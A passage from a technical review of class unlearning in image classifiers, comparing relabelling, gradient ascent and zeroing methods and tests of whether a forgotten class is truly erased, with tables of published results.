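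Gradient ascent could explain the truck result. It moves the features of a truck image away from truck and towards the other classes, in proportion to their current probabilities. Automobile is usually the second most likely class, so the features move mostly towards it. The same weights process every image, so photographs of deer can also drift towards automobile, even though deer and trucks share few features. Automobile appears to gain accuracy because the model now predicts it more often for all images. The airplane result also fits this explanation if bird is the second most likely class for airplanes. The cat result fits less well, because the second most likely class for a cat would normally be dog, yet the model classified dogs as horses.

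On this account, a class can lose accuracy because it shares features with the forgotten class or because its images lie close to whichever class takes over the forgotten images. Relabelling with a single replacement class should also carry the second risk, since it deliberately raises one class's logit, as with the dog that became a truck. Random labels spread the increase over all the wrong classes, which may be why they harmed distant images much less than gradient ascent did in the CIFAR-10 test.

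The measurements by Shin and colleagues can't establish how often the two baselines harm unrelated classes. They tested gradient ascent on a model that was not trained only on CIFAR-10 images, and they had no retrained model for comparison. They also did not report distances between classes in CLIP's feature space, where frogs may be closer to airplanes than they look to a person, perhaps because of similar backgrounds.

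## What decides how much the other classes lose

Published results for random relabelling on CIFAR-10 range from slight to severe damage. When Gao and colleagues removed a class this way, accuracy on the retained classes was less than two points below that of the retrained model. In *Learning to Unlearn*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2023) relabelled 16 scattered images, and test accuracy fell from 92.59% to 11.79%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When they also trained on the retained images, test accuracy stayed at 91.65%.

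### What retained images add to the loss

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* gives the loss for random labels with retained images included. Let $D_f$ be the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, $\tilde y$ the wrong label and $y$ the true one:

$$L = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} -\log p_{\tilde y}(x) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x \in D_r} -\log p_y(x)$$

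A trained network already fits the retained images, so at first the second term has almost no gradient and the wrong labels determine the step. Once the wrong labels start to damage a retained class, the loss on that class's images rises and the second term pushes the weights back.

In the earlier example with fur, snout and wheels, one step on a cat labelled as a truck also turned the dog beside a car into a truck. Suppose the next step uses the dog image with its true label, again at a learning rate of 0.5:

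| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog image, after the relabelling step | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog image, after the retained step | 1.9 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Cat image, after the relabelling step | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Cat image, after the retained step | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.3 |

The network recognises the dog again and still doesn't recognise the cat. It now labels the cat as a dog, which is a more natural mistake for a network that was never trained on cats.

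The weight $\lambda$ differs between experiments that use the same method name. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines random labelling as further training on the whole training set, with new wrong labels for the forget set in each epoch. If every image counts equally, $\lambda$ is $|D_r|/|D_f|$, which is 9 when forgetting one class of CIFAR-10 and 99 when forgetting one class of CIFAR-100. But the paper also describes using batches with equal numbers of forget and retained images, which makes $\lambda$ 1.

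### The same method with and without the retain set

*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; not the Chen behind Boundary Shrink) has the most direct comparison. It compares random labelling with the retained images mixed in to random labelling on the forget set alone. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, and FaceScrub contains photographs of celebrities, with one class per person. The last two columns give forget accuracy, then retained accuracy, on test images. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

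| Dataset, network, classes removed | Original, retained | Retrained, retained | Random labels with retained images | Random labels, forget set alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG, 1 | 95.52 | 95.56 | 0.95 / 95.97 | 5.91 / 80.41 |
| SVHN, VGG, 3 | 95.39 | 95.90 | 0.03 / 96.67 | 0.23 / 52.38 |
| CIFAR-10, Vision Transformer, 1 | 83.80 | 86.57 | 6.43 / 87.60 | 4.70 / 80.69 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, 10 | 73.31 | 75.36 | 2.33 / 74.68 | 0.33 / 66.63 |
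| FaceScrub, ResNet, 2 | 96.17 | 96.31 | 0.00 / 74.69 | 0.00 / 78.72 |

Leaving out the retained images lowered retained accuracy by 15.6 points when a single SVHN digit was removed, by 6.9 points on CIFAR-10, and by 8.1 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 experiment may have removed only one class. The text gives the number as ten, but a table of running times with the same accuracies gives it as one. The forget accuracies after unlearning are also all multiples of a third of a point, as they would be if averaged over three runs on one class's 100 test images.

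More than half of the 6.9-point gap comes from extra training rather than protection against damage. The original CIFAR-10 network scored 83.80% on the retained classes, and further training with retained images raised this to 87.60%. Relabelling on the forget set alone lost only 3.1 points compared with the original.

On FaceScrub, both versions ended more than 17 points below the retrained model, and the version with retained images did worse. Gradient ascent also did worse with retained images, reaching a retained accuracy of 65.59%, compared with 79.09% without them. The extra training itself may have lowered accuracy, for example because the learning rate was too high for this network. Training on the retained faces alone would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include it.

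*Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) also compares the two situations, using its own method. This method leaves the network unchanged and trains a small extra layer that alters the feature vectors before they reach the output layer. Without retained images, it uses each class's output row in place of that class's typical feature vector. The only relabelling method in the comparison is Boundary Shrink, which trains on the forget set alone with nearest-class labels. The last three columns again give forget accuracy, then retained accuracy, on test images.

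| Dataset, network, classes removed | Retrained, retained | Extra layer, with retained images | Extra layer, without | Boundary Shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 1 | 94.1 | 1.9 / 93.5 | 4.0 / 93.2 | 11.8 / 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, 5 | 74.4 | 0.2 / 73.4 | 0.2 / 69.3 | 20.7 / 52.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34, 10 | 59.7 | 0.6 / 58.7 | 0.5 / 51.6 | 22.0 / 47.9 |

Having no retained images lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, then by 4.1 and 7.1 as the tasks became harder. Boundary Shrink lost between 10 and 22 points against the retrained model and still left many forgotten images correctly classified. Almudévar and Ortega list one setting for it on each dataset, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and 10 epochs (15 on Tiny ImageNet), and no search range. Zhou and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and got more complete forgetting from nearest-class labels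 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, at a similar retained accuracy.

Retained images also need enough weight in training. In the loss for the extra layer, $\beta$ sets the weight of forgetting relative to retention. Almudévar and Ortega used 0.001 throughout, after testing values from 0.0001 to 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, retained accuracy on CIFAR-100 was at most 30.7%, even though the training included retained images.

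### Learning rate and number of steps

The learning rate and the number of steps together determine roughly how far the weights move. In *CLUE*, Sayyed, Bastian and colleagues (2026) searched learning rates from 0.001 down to 0.00001 and between 2 and 20 passes through the forget set. The product of the two varies a thousandfold, and every combination would count as "random labels".

Training used the forget set alone. The *Supplementary Materials for CLUE* apply settings chosen on class 2 of each dataset (bird in CIFAR-10) to other classes. Each cell below gives forget accuracy in percent, then how many percentage points retained test accuracy fell below the retrained model's.

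| Network and dataset | Class 2 (used for tuning) | Class 0 | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 / 15.4 | 21.5 / 16.6 | 23.5 / 11.5 (class 6) |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 26.0 / 4.6 | 0.0 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 19.0 (class 12) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 20.0 / 8.0 | 8.6 / 11.0 | 20.1 / 8.3 (class 6) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 8.7 / 8.4 | 14.4 / 11.0 | 0.6 / 18.8 (class 12) |

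With the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, forgetting one class lowered accuracy on the other classes by 4.6 points, while forgetting another class with the same settings lowered it by 37.0. Forgetting was incomplete in the 4.6-point run, where the network still recognised a quarter of the forget set. Retained accuracy fell by about 19 points or more in all three CIFAR-100 runs that removed the class almost completely. A small loss in retained accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the forget accuracy.

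Gradient ascent was even more sensitive to which class was removed. On CIFAR-10 with the Vision Transformer, trying to remove class 2 had almost no effect, and the network still classified 94.57% of that class correctly. With the same settings, removing class 0 or class 6 reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 11.11%, or one ninth, which is the score of a network that gives every image the same retained label.

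The lack of retained images doesn't fully explain these losses. Sayyed and colleagues' method also uses only the forget set, training the network to respond to forget images as the original network responded to very noisy copies of them. When it was used to forget class 2 of CIFAR-10 on the Vision Transformer, the other classes lost 1.1 points, compared with 15.4 for random labels.

Settings also affect how well a network forgets. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning algorithms are far more sensitive to their settings than ordinary training is. In one test, using the CIFAR-10 settings with one step removed left a CIFAR-100 network vulnerable to a membership inference attack, which correctly flagged 24.5% of its targets at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

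### When training stops

A fixed number of epochs means different amounts of training on different datasets. A CIFAR-10 class has ten times as many training images as a CIFAR-100 class, so with equal batch sizes, ten epochs on a one-class forget set take ten times as many steps on CIFAR-10.

Cha and colleagues used a stricter rule, training at a learning rate of 0.001 until the network had learned every new label, or for about 100 epochs at most. The new labels were arbitrary, so the network had to memorise them image by image. The table gives test accuracy in percent after relabelling 16 or 256 scattered images without retained data.

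| Dataset and network | Before | 16 images | 256 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.59 | 11.79 | 8.87 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 77.10 | 53.11 | 5.95 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.01 | 71.57 | 38.29 |

Stopping as soon as the network gets the old labels wrong should do less damage because, as Cha and colleagues point out, it is easier to push an image across the nearest class boundary than to move it to a distant class. But stopping early doesn't help if the first few steps are already too large. When Cha and colleagues ran gradient ascent with this earlier stopping point, CIFAR-10 accuracy still fell to 15.87% with 16 images.

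These results show that even a tiny forget set can ruin a network. They don't transfer directly to class removal, where the images share a class and the network doesn't have to memorise each label.

### How many weights change

Relabelling can also do less damage if it changes fewer weights. Training only the last layer, for example, can't damage the features computed by the earlier layers. Gao and colleagues trained on random labels, updating either the whole network or only the last layer. On CIFAR-100, retained accuracy was 72.33% with the whole network and 73.87% with only the last layer, compared with 76.01% for the retrained model. Forget accuracy was close to zero with either form of relabelling.

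SalUn, which uses random labels but updates only the weights that matter most to the forget set, gave mixed results. The *Supplementary Materials for CLUE* report that SalUn without retained images reached 89.07% retained accuracy with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.22% for plain random labels, at a similar forget accuracy. But when Chen and colleagues ran SalUn without retained images on SVHN, it scored 80.38%, almost the same as the 80.41% for random labels. The two studies tuned SalUn differently, which could explain the disagreement.

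Sayyed and colleagues limit their method to the 1% of weights that matter most to the forget set. When they removed this limit for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, retained accuracy fell from 89.70% to 51.30%. Forget accuracy also fell, from 10.48% to zero, so some of the extra damage came with more complete forgetting.

For zeroing, the main setting is the number of weights removed, which varies widely between papers. *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025) removes parts of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and loses about 4 or 5 points of retained accuracy. *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning* (2021) removes the channels (groups of units in a convolutional layer) most specific to the forget class. On CIFAR-100, this reduced retained accuracy to nearly zero. The cut must therefore have removed channels that the other classes needed, although the paper takes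 the result as a sign that it cut the channels most relevant to the forget class. Both methods rely on further training to restore the lost accuracy.

### How many classes are removed

When Chen and colleagues used random labels on the forget set alone, removing three SVHN digits instead of one lowered retained accuracy by a further 28 points. Removing three digits involves roughly three times as many wrongly labelled images and, at a fixed number of epochs, three times as many training steps. The wrong labels also disturb the features of more classes, and the damage is spread over fewer remaining classes. When training also included retained images, removing three digits did no measurable harm.

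Removing even one more class can lower accuracy on the retained classes. In the *Supplementary Materials for CLUE*, Boundary Shrink removed two classes from a Vision Transformer, one after the other. Retained accuracy was then 84.23% on CIFAR-10 and 69.59% on CIFAR-100, about five points lower on each dataset than after removing one class.

### Repair after zeroing

Zeroing doesn't use a loss function, so retained images can't be included in one. These images can help choose which weights to zero, as in selective synaptic dampening, but after zeroing, only further training can make up for what the network has lost.

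In the example network, zeroing fur left the dog image with logits of 0 for cat, 2.4 for dog and 3 for truck. One training step on that image with its true label, at a learning rate of 0.5, changes them to −0.1, 3.6 and 1.8. The step raises the weight of snout as evidence for a dog and lowers the weight of wheels as evidence for a truck, so the network can now recognise this dog without fur.

*Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* reports retained accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10 test images before and after such a repair phase of 3 to 5 epochs.

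| Class removed | Original | After zeroing | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.13 | 90.34 | 92.47 |
| 2 | 94.58 | 89.79 | 94.00 |
| 3 | 94.77 | 90.38 | 95.27 |

Forget accuracy was 0.0% after repair in all three cases, and the whole procedure took about 16 seconds. Repair also restored the nearly useless networks in *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, which reports final accuracies within 0.59 points of the retrained model's in every class. After such heavy pruning, most of the final accuracy depends on the repair, so it is a poor measure of how selective the zeroing was.

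UNSIR first trains a network on noise designed to disrupt the forget class and then repairs it. Sayyed and colleagues omitted the repair because they allowed no retained data, and retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 was 14.23%. Almudévar and Ortega included one epoch of repair and got 91.3% with ResNet-18. The networks and settings differ, but the repair probably accounts for most of the 77-point gap.

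### Substitutes for the retain set

An owner without retained images can make rough substitutes from the forget set. Cha and colleagues altered copies of each forgotten image until the original network assigned them to other classes, then trained on the copies with those labels. When 16 CIFAR-10 images were relabelled, test accuracy was 79.15% with the altered copies and 11.79% without them. Using real retained images gave an accuracy about 12 points higher than using the copies.

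Chen and colleagues use similar altered images to find the main directions of the retained classes' inputs to each layer. They then remove those directions from every weight update. In the last layer, if $P$ is the matrix that removes them, the update for a forgotten image uses $Ph$ instead of its feature vector $h$, and the logit of another image changes by

$$\Delta z_k(x') = \eta\,(q_k - p_k)\,(Ph \cdot h')$$

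This is zero whenever $h'$ lies within the protected directions. On SVHN, protecting these directions raised retained accuracy after random labelling from 80.41% to 95.01%, with a forget accuracy of 1.46%. Protecting randomly chosen directions instead lowered retained accuracy to 59.08%, so the benefit depends on which directions are protected.

### What the retain set costs

Papers usually present relabelling as a quick operation on the images to be forgotten. Adding the retain set makes each epoch ten times as long for one class of CIFAR-10 and a hundred times as long for one class of CIFAR-100. A smaller sample takes less time, and the UNSIR repair on CIFAR-10 used only 1,000 images per retained class. On Tiny ImageNet, the extra layer of Almudévar and Ortega was 757 times as fast as retraining when it used no retained images and 233 times as fast when it used them.

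The owner must also still have the images. Sayyed and colleagues note that many organisations discard training data because of privacy law or internal rules, and that people who use a pretrained model may never have had it. They give the example of a home camera that has to forget one member of the household. Storing everyone else's photographs on the device to do this would use memory and create a new privacy risk.

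An owner who keeps the full retain set can also retrain from scratch, so the remaining advantage of relabelling is speed. In the CIFAR-100 test by Chen and colleagues, random relabelling with retained images took 5 minutes and 14 seconds, while retraining took 82 minutes.

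## Whether the class is erased or only hidden

Zeroing or deleting the output row for "cat" doesn't change the feature vectors the network produces for photographs of cats. Anyone who has the network and some labelled photographs can recover the class by fitting a new row to those features. The same is true of masking and linear filtration, and of relabelling if the training updates only the last layer.

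Relabelling usually trains the whole network, so it could also destroy the features that distinguish cats from other classes. Forget accuracy falls to zero whether or not this happens, so it can't be used to tell.

### Why outputs can't settle the matter

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no other score based on outputs can reveal it either. They start with a model retrained without any images of cats. They then enlarge its last hidden layer with all the features that the original model computed, connecting these to the outputs with weights of zero. The enlarged model gives the same outputs as the retrained one for every image, so it gets the same accuracies and the same result on any membership inference test that uses only outputs. Yet its hidden layer contains everything the original model had learned about cats. Bhattacharjee and colleagues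 built such a network for handwritten digits, and its logits matched the retrained model's exactly.

Nobody would unlearn a class this way, so the proof only shows a limit of output tests. Row deletion is the realistic case. It reduces forget accuracy to zero but leaves the features unchanged.

Tests of a network's internals need the retrained model as a reference, because some trace of the class is normal even without training on it. For example, a network trained on dogs, deer and horses, but not cats, computes features that also suit cats. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore retrain several models from different random starting points and check whether the unlearned model's score falls within their range. A score above the range suggests that the method hid the class, and one below it that the method removed more than retraining would.

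### Refitting the last layer

The simplest internal test keeps the hidden layers fixed and fits a new output layer to labelled images of all the classes, including the forgotten one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use ridge regression, which has an exact solution. If $h_x$ is the feature vector of image $x$ and $y_x$ is its label, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the new weights are

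$$W = \Bigl(\sum_x h_x h_x^T + \lambda I\Bigr)^{-1} \sum_x h_x\, y_x^T$$

Each column of $W$ holds the weights for one class, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps them from growing too large. The formula depends on the network only through its feature vectors. Deleting an output row doesn't change those vectors, so the refit produces the same layer as it would for the original network.

A high score on this test is hard to interpret on its own. The refit uses real images of the forgotten class with their true labels, so the last layer may learn a class that the hidden layers never learned.

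### Mapping the features back

Another test asks whether the original network's features are still there in a different arrangement. It looks for a single matrix $M$ that turns the unlearned network's feature vector $h'_x$ into the original's:

$$M h'_x \approx h_x$$

The original output layer then classifies the converted vectors. After row deletion, the two sets of features are identical, so $M$ can leave them unchanged.

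Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied both tests to a small convolutional network after removing class 3, which is the digit 3 in MNIST and dresses in Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Forget accuracy was 0.000 for every model below except the original. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class after each test, as a fraction.

| Model | MNIST, refit | MNIST, feature map | Fashion-MNIST, refit | Fashion-MNIST, feature map |
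|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.877 |
| Retrained | 0.953 | 0.586 | 0.918 | 0.426 |
| Output row deleted | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.877 |
| Random labels | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.951 | 0.863 |

On MNIST, the refit barely separates random labels (0.985) from retraining (0.953). A network that can recognise the other nine digits detects strokes and curves that also make up a 3, so a new output row can combine them to detect a 3. Since the retrained model already scores 0.953, no method could score more than 0.047 higher.

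The feature map gives a much larger gap, with 0.965 for the network trained on random labels and 0.586 for the retrained one. The matrix has to reproduce the original network's features for a 3, not just features that separate 3s from other digits. After training on random labels, the features are still close enough to the original's for one matrix to undo the change. Nothing in the retrained network's training pushed it towards the same features. Its scores varied from 0.47 to 0.71 between runs, all far below 0.965.

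Part of this gap may come from the networks' different starting weights rather than from the loss of the digit 3. Relabelling starts from the original network's weights, whereas retraining starts from random ones, and networks with different starting weights can compute different features even when they learn the same classes. The comparison doesn't include a second network trained on all ten digits from a new starting point, which would show how much this matters. The result does show that a single linear map can restore the original network's recognition of 3s after random relabelling. It's less certain how low the score should be for a network that has truly lost the class.

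Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how well a linear function of the features can tell 3s from the other digits. It explained 0.837 of the variance in the original network, 0.820 after random relabelling and 0.729 in the retrained network. The drop from relabelling was about a sixth of the drop from retraining.

A plausible reason that relabelling preserves the class internally is that the network has to detect 3s to respond to them differently. Random labels train it to spread its probability over the wrong classes for a 3 while staying confident about every other digit. The need to detect 3s could also explain why the refit scores after random labels were slightly above the original network's on both datasets.

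Selective synaptic dampening, which nearly zeroes some of the weights, did not remove the class from the features either. On MNIST it left a forget accuracy of 0.367, but the feature map recovered 0.971, the same as for the original model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tuned the MNIST methods only once, so better settings might have worked better.

### When the refit is informative

The refit is more useful when the classes are harder to tell apart. Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed the cat class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Here they tested a simplified version of SalUn, not plain random labels. This version trains on random labels and on retained images while updating only half of the weights, and its forget accuracy was zero. After the refit, the network classified 87.6% of cats correctly, compared with 65.8% for the retrained networks and 85.1% for the original. The retrained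 networks ranged only from 64.6% to 67.2%, so the 22-point gap is clear evidence that features learned from cats remained.

The same experiment includes a method that removes the directions in which cats differ most from the retained classes. After that edit, the refit recovered 0.0% of cats. A network that had never seen a cat would have scored about 66%, so 0.0% is not what ideal forgetting would produce.

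A low score can also be specific to one layer. In the MNIST network, a linear function of the features explained 0.014 of the variance at the layer where this kind of edit took place, but 0.46 one layer later. The edited layer still held the information in a form that a linear test couldn't detect, and the next layer made it accessible again. Internal tests can therefore find a hidden class but can't prove that a class is gone from every layer in every form.

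### Suppression at the output layer

Hatami and colleagues checked whether unlearning methods hide the class by changing the last layer. This layer adds the same constant $b_k$ to class $k$'s logit for every image, so lowering $b_k$ far enough stops the network from predicting the class without changing any feature. They found that several unlearning methods lower this constant substantially.

A low constant doesn't prove that the class is merely hidden, since ordinary training also lowers the constant of a class that it rarely or never sees. The retrained network shows such a shift too. What matters is whether the features changed as well, and Hatami and colleagues measure this with a score called selectivity. At a given layer it is

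$$(\text{AUC}_{\text{before}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{after}}) - (\text{ACC}_{\text{before}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{after}})$$

The AUC is the probability that a linear classifier, working from that layer's features, ranks a random forgotten image as more likely to belong to the forget class than a random retained image. ACC is how accurately the layer's features separate the retained classes from each other. The score is the drop in AUC minus the drop in ACC, so if AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.70 and ACC from 90% to 85%, the score is 20 percentage points. Masking a logit changes neither AUC nor ACC, so it scores zero. A method that lowers ACC more than AUC gets a negative score.

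For a five-layer network that had to forget cats and dogs, Hatami and colleagues report weak, near-zero or negative selectivity for the existing methods they compared, including random relabelling. Their method, DAMP, came closer to the retrained network. It removes directions specific to the forgotten class from each layer, with larger changes in deeper layers. The difference between methods did not show up in accuracy. When the same kind of network had to forget one CIFAR-10 class, retained accuracy was 90.39% with random relabelling, 90.33% with DAMP and 90.70% for the retrained model, and forget accuracy was zero for all three.

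Selectivity is useful for spotting pure output suppression, but a higher score is not always better, because a method that scores above the retrained network has removed more than it should. The formula also gives one point of AUC the same weight as one point of accuracy, which is arbitrary.

### Comparing whole representations

The tests so far concern features of the forgotten class. Another approach compares all the features of two networks at once. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, use centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the feature vectors that two networks compute for the same images, one row per image, after subtracting each feature's average. In its common linear form, the measure is

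$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^T Y\|_F^2}{\|X^T X\|_F\,\|Y^T Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if one network's features are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's, and 0 if no linear relation exists between them. Two networks can therefore score highly even if they number their units differently.

Most unlearning experiments remove one class, or a few, from a small dataset. Kim and colleagues removed between 100 and 300 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. In one test they removed 100 random classes from ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. The unlearned models that came close to the retrained model in accuracy all had features more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. Other methods avoided this similarity only by ruining the features. The methods also ranked differently when compared by features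 instead of accuracy.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because an unlearned model should keep the features that serve the nine hundred remaining classes. The unlearned model also starts from the original's weights, so it would resemble the original even if it had lost everything specific to the removed classes. CKA can't separate these causes because it gives a single figure for all the features.

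Kim and colleagues add a more specific test of how well the features work on other image collections. Each new image gets the label of the images whose features are nearest to its own. When the removed classes are chosen at random, similar classes usually remain and preserve the relevant features, so the researchers also remove classes that resemble those in a given collection. A model that has really forgotten these classes should then do worse on that collection, as the retrained model does.

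Hatami and colleagues examine the forgotten class more directly, by measuring how far apart a network's features for frogs, deer, dogs, horses and ships are after it has unlearned frogs. They report that existing methods either kept frogs too distinct or distorted the distances between the retained classes. They also object that random relabelling changes these distances by assigning the forgotten class to arbitrary classes.

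### Recovery without images of the class

A refit with thousands of labelled images provides a lot of outside information. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, measure how much of the class can be recovered without training on any images. They generate random feature vectors and use those the unlearned network is least certain about as stand-ins for the forgotten class. They adjust only the output layer and measure accuracy on real test images. For comparison, they run an earlier test that uses five real images of the class.

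The table gives the forget accuracy of ResNet-18 in percent, averaged over all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and over ten selected classes of each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Before the test | After, no images | After, five images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 0.00 | 32.72 | 10.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random labels | 12.84 | 71.57 | 41.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 0.00 | 46.70 | 39.60 |
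| CIFAR-100 | Random labels | 2.70 | 81.90 | 58.20 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Retrained | 0.00 | 39.40 | 4.20 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random labels | 0.80 | 49.60 | 59.20 |

A CIFAR-10 network that was never trained on the forgotten class can go from 0% to 33% accuracy on that class without seeing any images of it. Images of an unfamiliar class tend to fall between the known classes, where the network is uncertain, so an output for uncertain cases catches many of them. Only recovery beyond this level is evidence of incomplete forgetting.

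On CIFAR-10, the model unlearned with random labels scored 39 points higher than the retrained model, although the method had never removed some of that accuracy. Its lowest accuracy for any class was 63.6%, above the retrained model's highest of 54.1%. On Tiny ImageNet the gap was only 10 points and the two models' results for individual classes overlapped, but with five real images the gap was 55 points. A small gap on one test is therefore little evidence that the class is gone, because the test may be weak.

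Recovery usually costs some accuracy on the retained classes, because the restored output also claims images that belong to them. On Tiny ImageNet, the test without images lowered retained accuracy after random labels from 67.25% to 61.45%. Dehghani and colleagues combine the two effects in a relearning score:

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{2 R_r R_f}{R_r + R_f}$$

$R_f$ is the rise in forget accuracy and $R_r$ is 1 minus the fall in retained accuracy, both as fractions. If forget accuracy rises by 0.33 and retained accuracy falls by 0.03, the score is 0.49. The difference is this score minus the score of the model retrained without the same class. For random labels, the largest difference for any class was 0.58 on CIFAR-10, 0.51 on CIFAR-100 and 0.25 on Tiny ImageNet. These are worst cases, so they overstate the typical difference, especially where each class has few test images.

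### Further training

Another test is to continue training the whole network and check whether the forgotten material returns. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues did this for individual images in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They chose 500 unusual photographs of airplanes from CIFAR-10, because a retrained network still classifies typical airplanes correctly, which would leave nothing to measure. After unlearning, accuracy on these photographs was about 50%, close to the retrained network's.

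They then trained each network on retained images only. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100% after random relabelling, while the retained model stayed just under 50%. Since this training used no forgotten photographs, the networks must have kept information about them.

Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning had changed the weights. Random relabelling was one of the methods that left the weights close to their original values, and further training apparently moved them back towards the original solution. Methods that changed the weights more resisted recovery better but lost more test accuracy. One of the most resistant methods added random noise to every weight before training on the retained images.

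The result doesn't directly apply to removing whole classes. Siddiqui and colleagues left 4,500 airplanes in the retain set, so training still used the airplane output. When the owner removes an entire class, further training on the retained images lowers that class's logit.

Hatami and colleagues report that whole classes appeared to recover when they removed CIFAR-10 classes one after another by random relabelling. Average accuracy over all the classes removed so far was 0% after the first class, airplane, but 44.5% after the second, automobile. Automobile was at 0%, so airplane must have returned to 89%. After nine classes the average was 78.0% with random relabelling, but the average stayed at zero for the retrained model and for masking.

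A return this complete is suspicious. It would also occur if the later rounds treated airplane as a retained class and trained on airplanes with their true labels. The description of the experiment doesn't rule this out, so the figures are poor evidence of hidden knowledge, but they are a good reason to check earlier deletions after each new one.

The speed of relearning can also be misleading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on data in which 1% of the images carried a hidden trigger and a false label, so that the trigger caused the networks to predict that label. They then used the simplified SalUn to remove this effect. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that produced the false label, for two kinds of trigger. The clean network had not been exposed to the trigger before the test.

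| Trigger and network | After unlearning | After refitting the last layer | After five steps of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, SalUn | 0 | 95 | 87 |
| Small patch, clean network | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Faint noise pattern, SalUn | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Faint noise pattern, clean network | 0 | 58 | 88 |

Both the refit and the further training used some triggered images. For the patch, both tests indicate that SalUn left the trigger inside the network. For the noise pattern, the refit also indicates this, but the clean network learned the trigger faster than the unlearned one relearned it. Fast relearning is therefore evidence of hidden knowledge only if a clean network learns more slowly, and slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

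### Forgetting too visibly

An unlearned network's outputs on forgotten images can also reveal that it was not retrained. A retrained network mostly labels automobiles as trucks, whereas random labels train the network to give truck no more than an equal share of the probability. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram (2025), who documented the retrained network's tendency to choose truck, built a membership inference test on this difference in *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*.

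The test uses one number per image, the probability that the network assigns to truck. A simple classifier learns to separate real trucks from the other retained classes by this number, and is then applied to automobiles. If the network behaves like a retrained one, the classifier labels the automobiles as trucks. The score is the share of automobiles that it does not label as trucks.

Wang and colleagues trained a second attack to distinguish an unlearned network's outputs from those of a retrained one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Both tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

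| Method | Automobiles that don't pass as trucks (%) | Accuracy of the second attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.1 | none |
| Random labels | 80.7 | 96.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 75.9 | 84.5 |
| Further training on the retain set | 22.1 | 72.6 |
| Reweighting, whole network | 51.4 | 71.1 |
| Reweighting, two layers | 3.1 | 68.0 |

Random labels did worse than gradient ascent on both tests, and the second attack almost always recognised them. Yet they scored 94.99% on the standard membership inference test, where the retrained model scores 100%. That test measures only whether the network still seems confident about the old label, and random labels suppress that confidence very well.

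Further training on the retained images uses no wrong labels, so it doesn't push automobile images away from the truck class. This probably explains why it leaves fewer signs, though it is otherwise a weak method of forgetting.

Wang and colleagues propose reweighting as a remedy. It trains the network towards the same target as DELETE, namely the original network's output with the forgotten class removed. For an image of an automobile, truck still scores highest among the remaining classes because the original network ranked it second.

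The remedy works best when the training updates only two layers, one in the middle of the network and the last one. When all layers were trained with the same target, 51.4% of automobiles failed to pass as trucks, compared with 3.1% when only those two were trained. The second attack gave similar results for the two versions, at 71.1% and 68.0%, so the first test may depend heavily on where its threshold is set. An appendix to the paper also describes that test with different groups of images. The large gap between random labels and retraining should hold despite these doubts, but small differences between methods may not.

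Wang and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between each network's probabilities and the retrained model's:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

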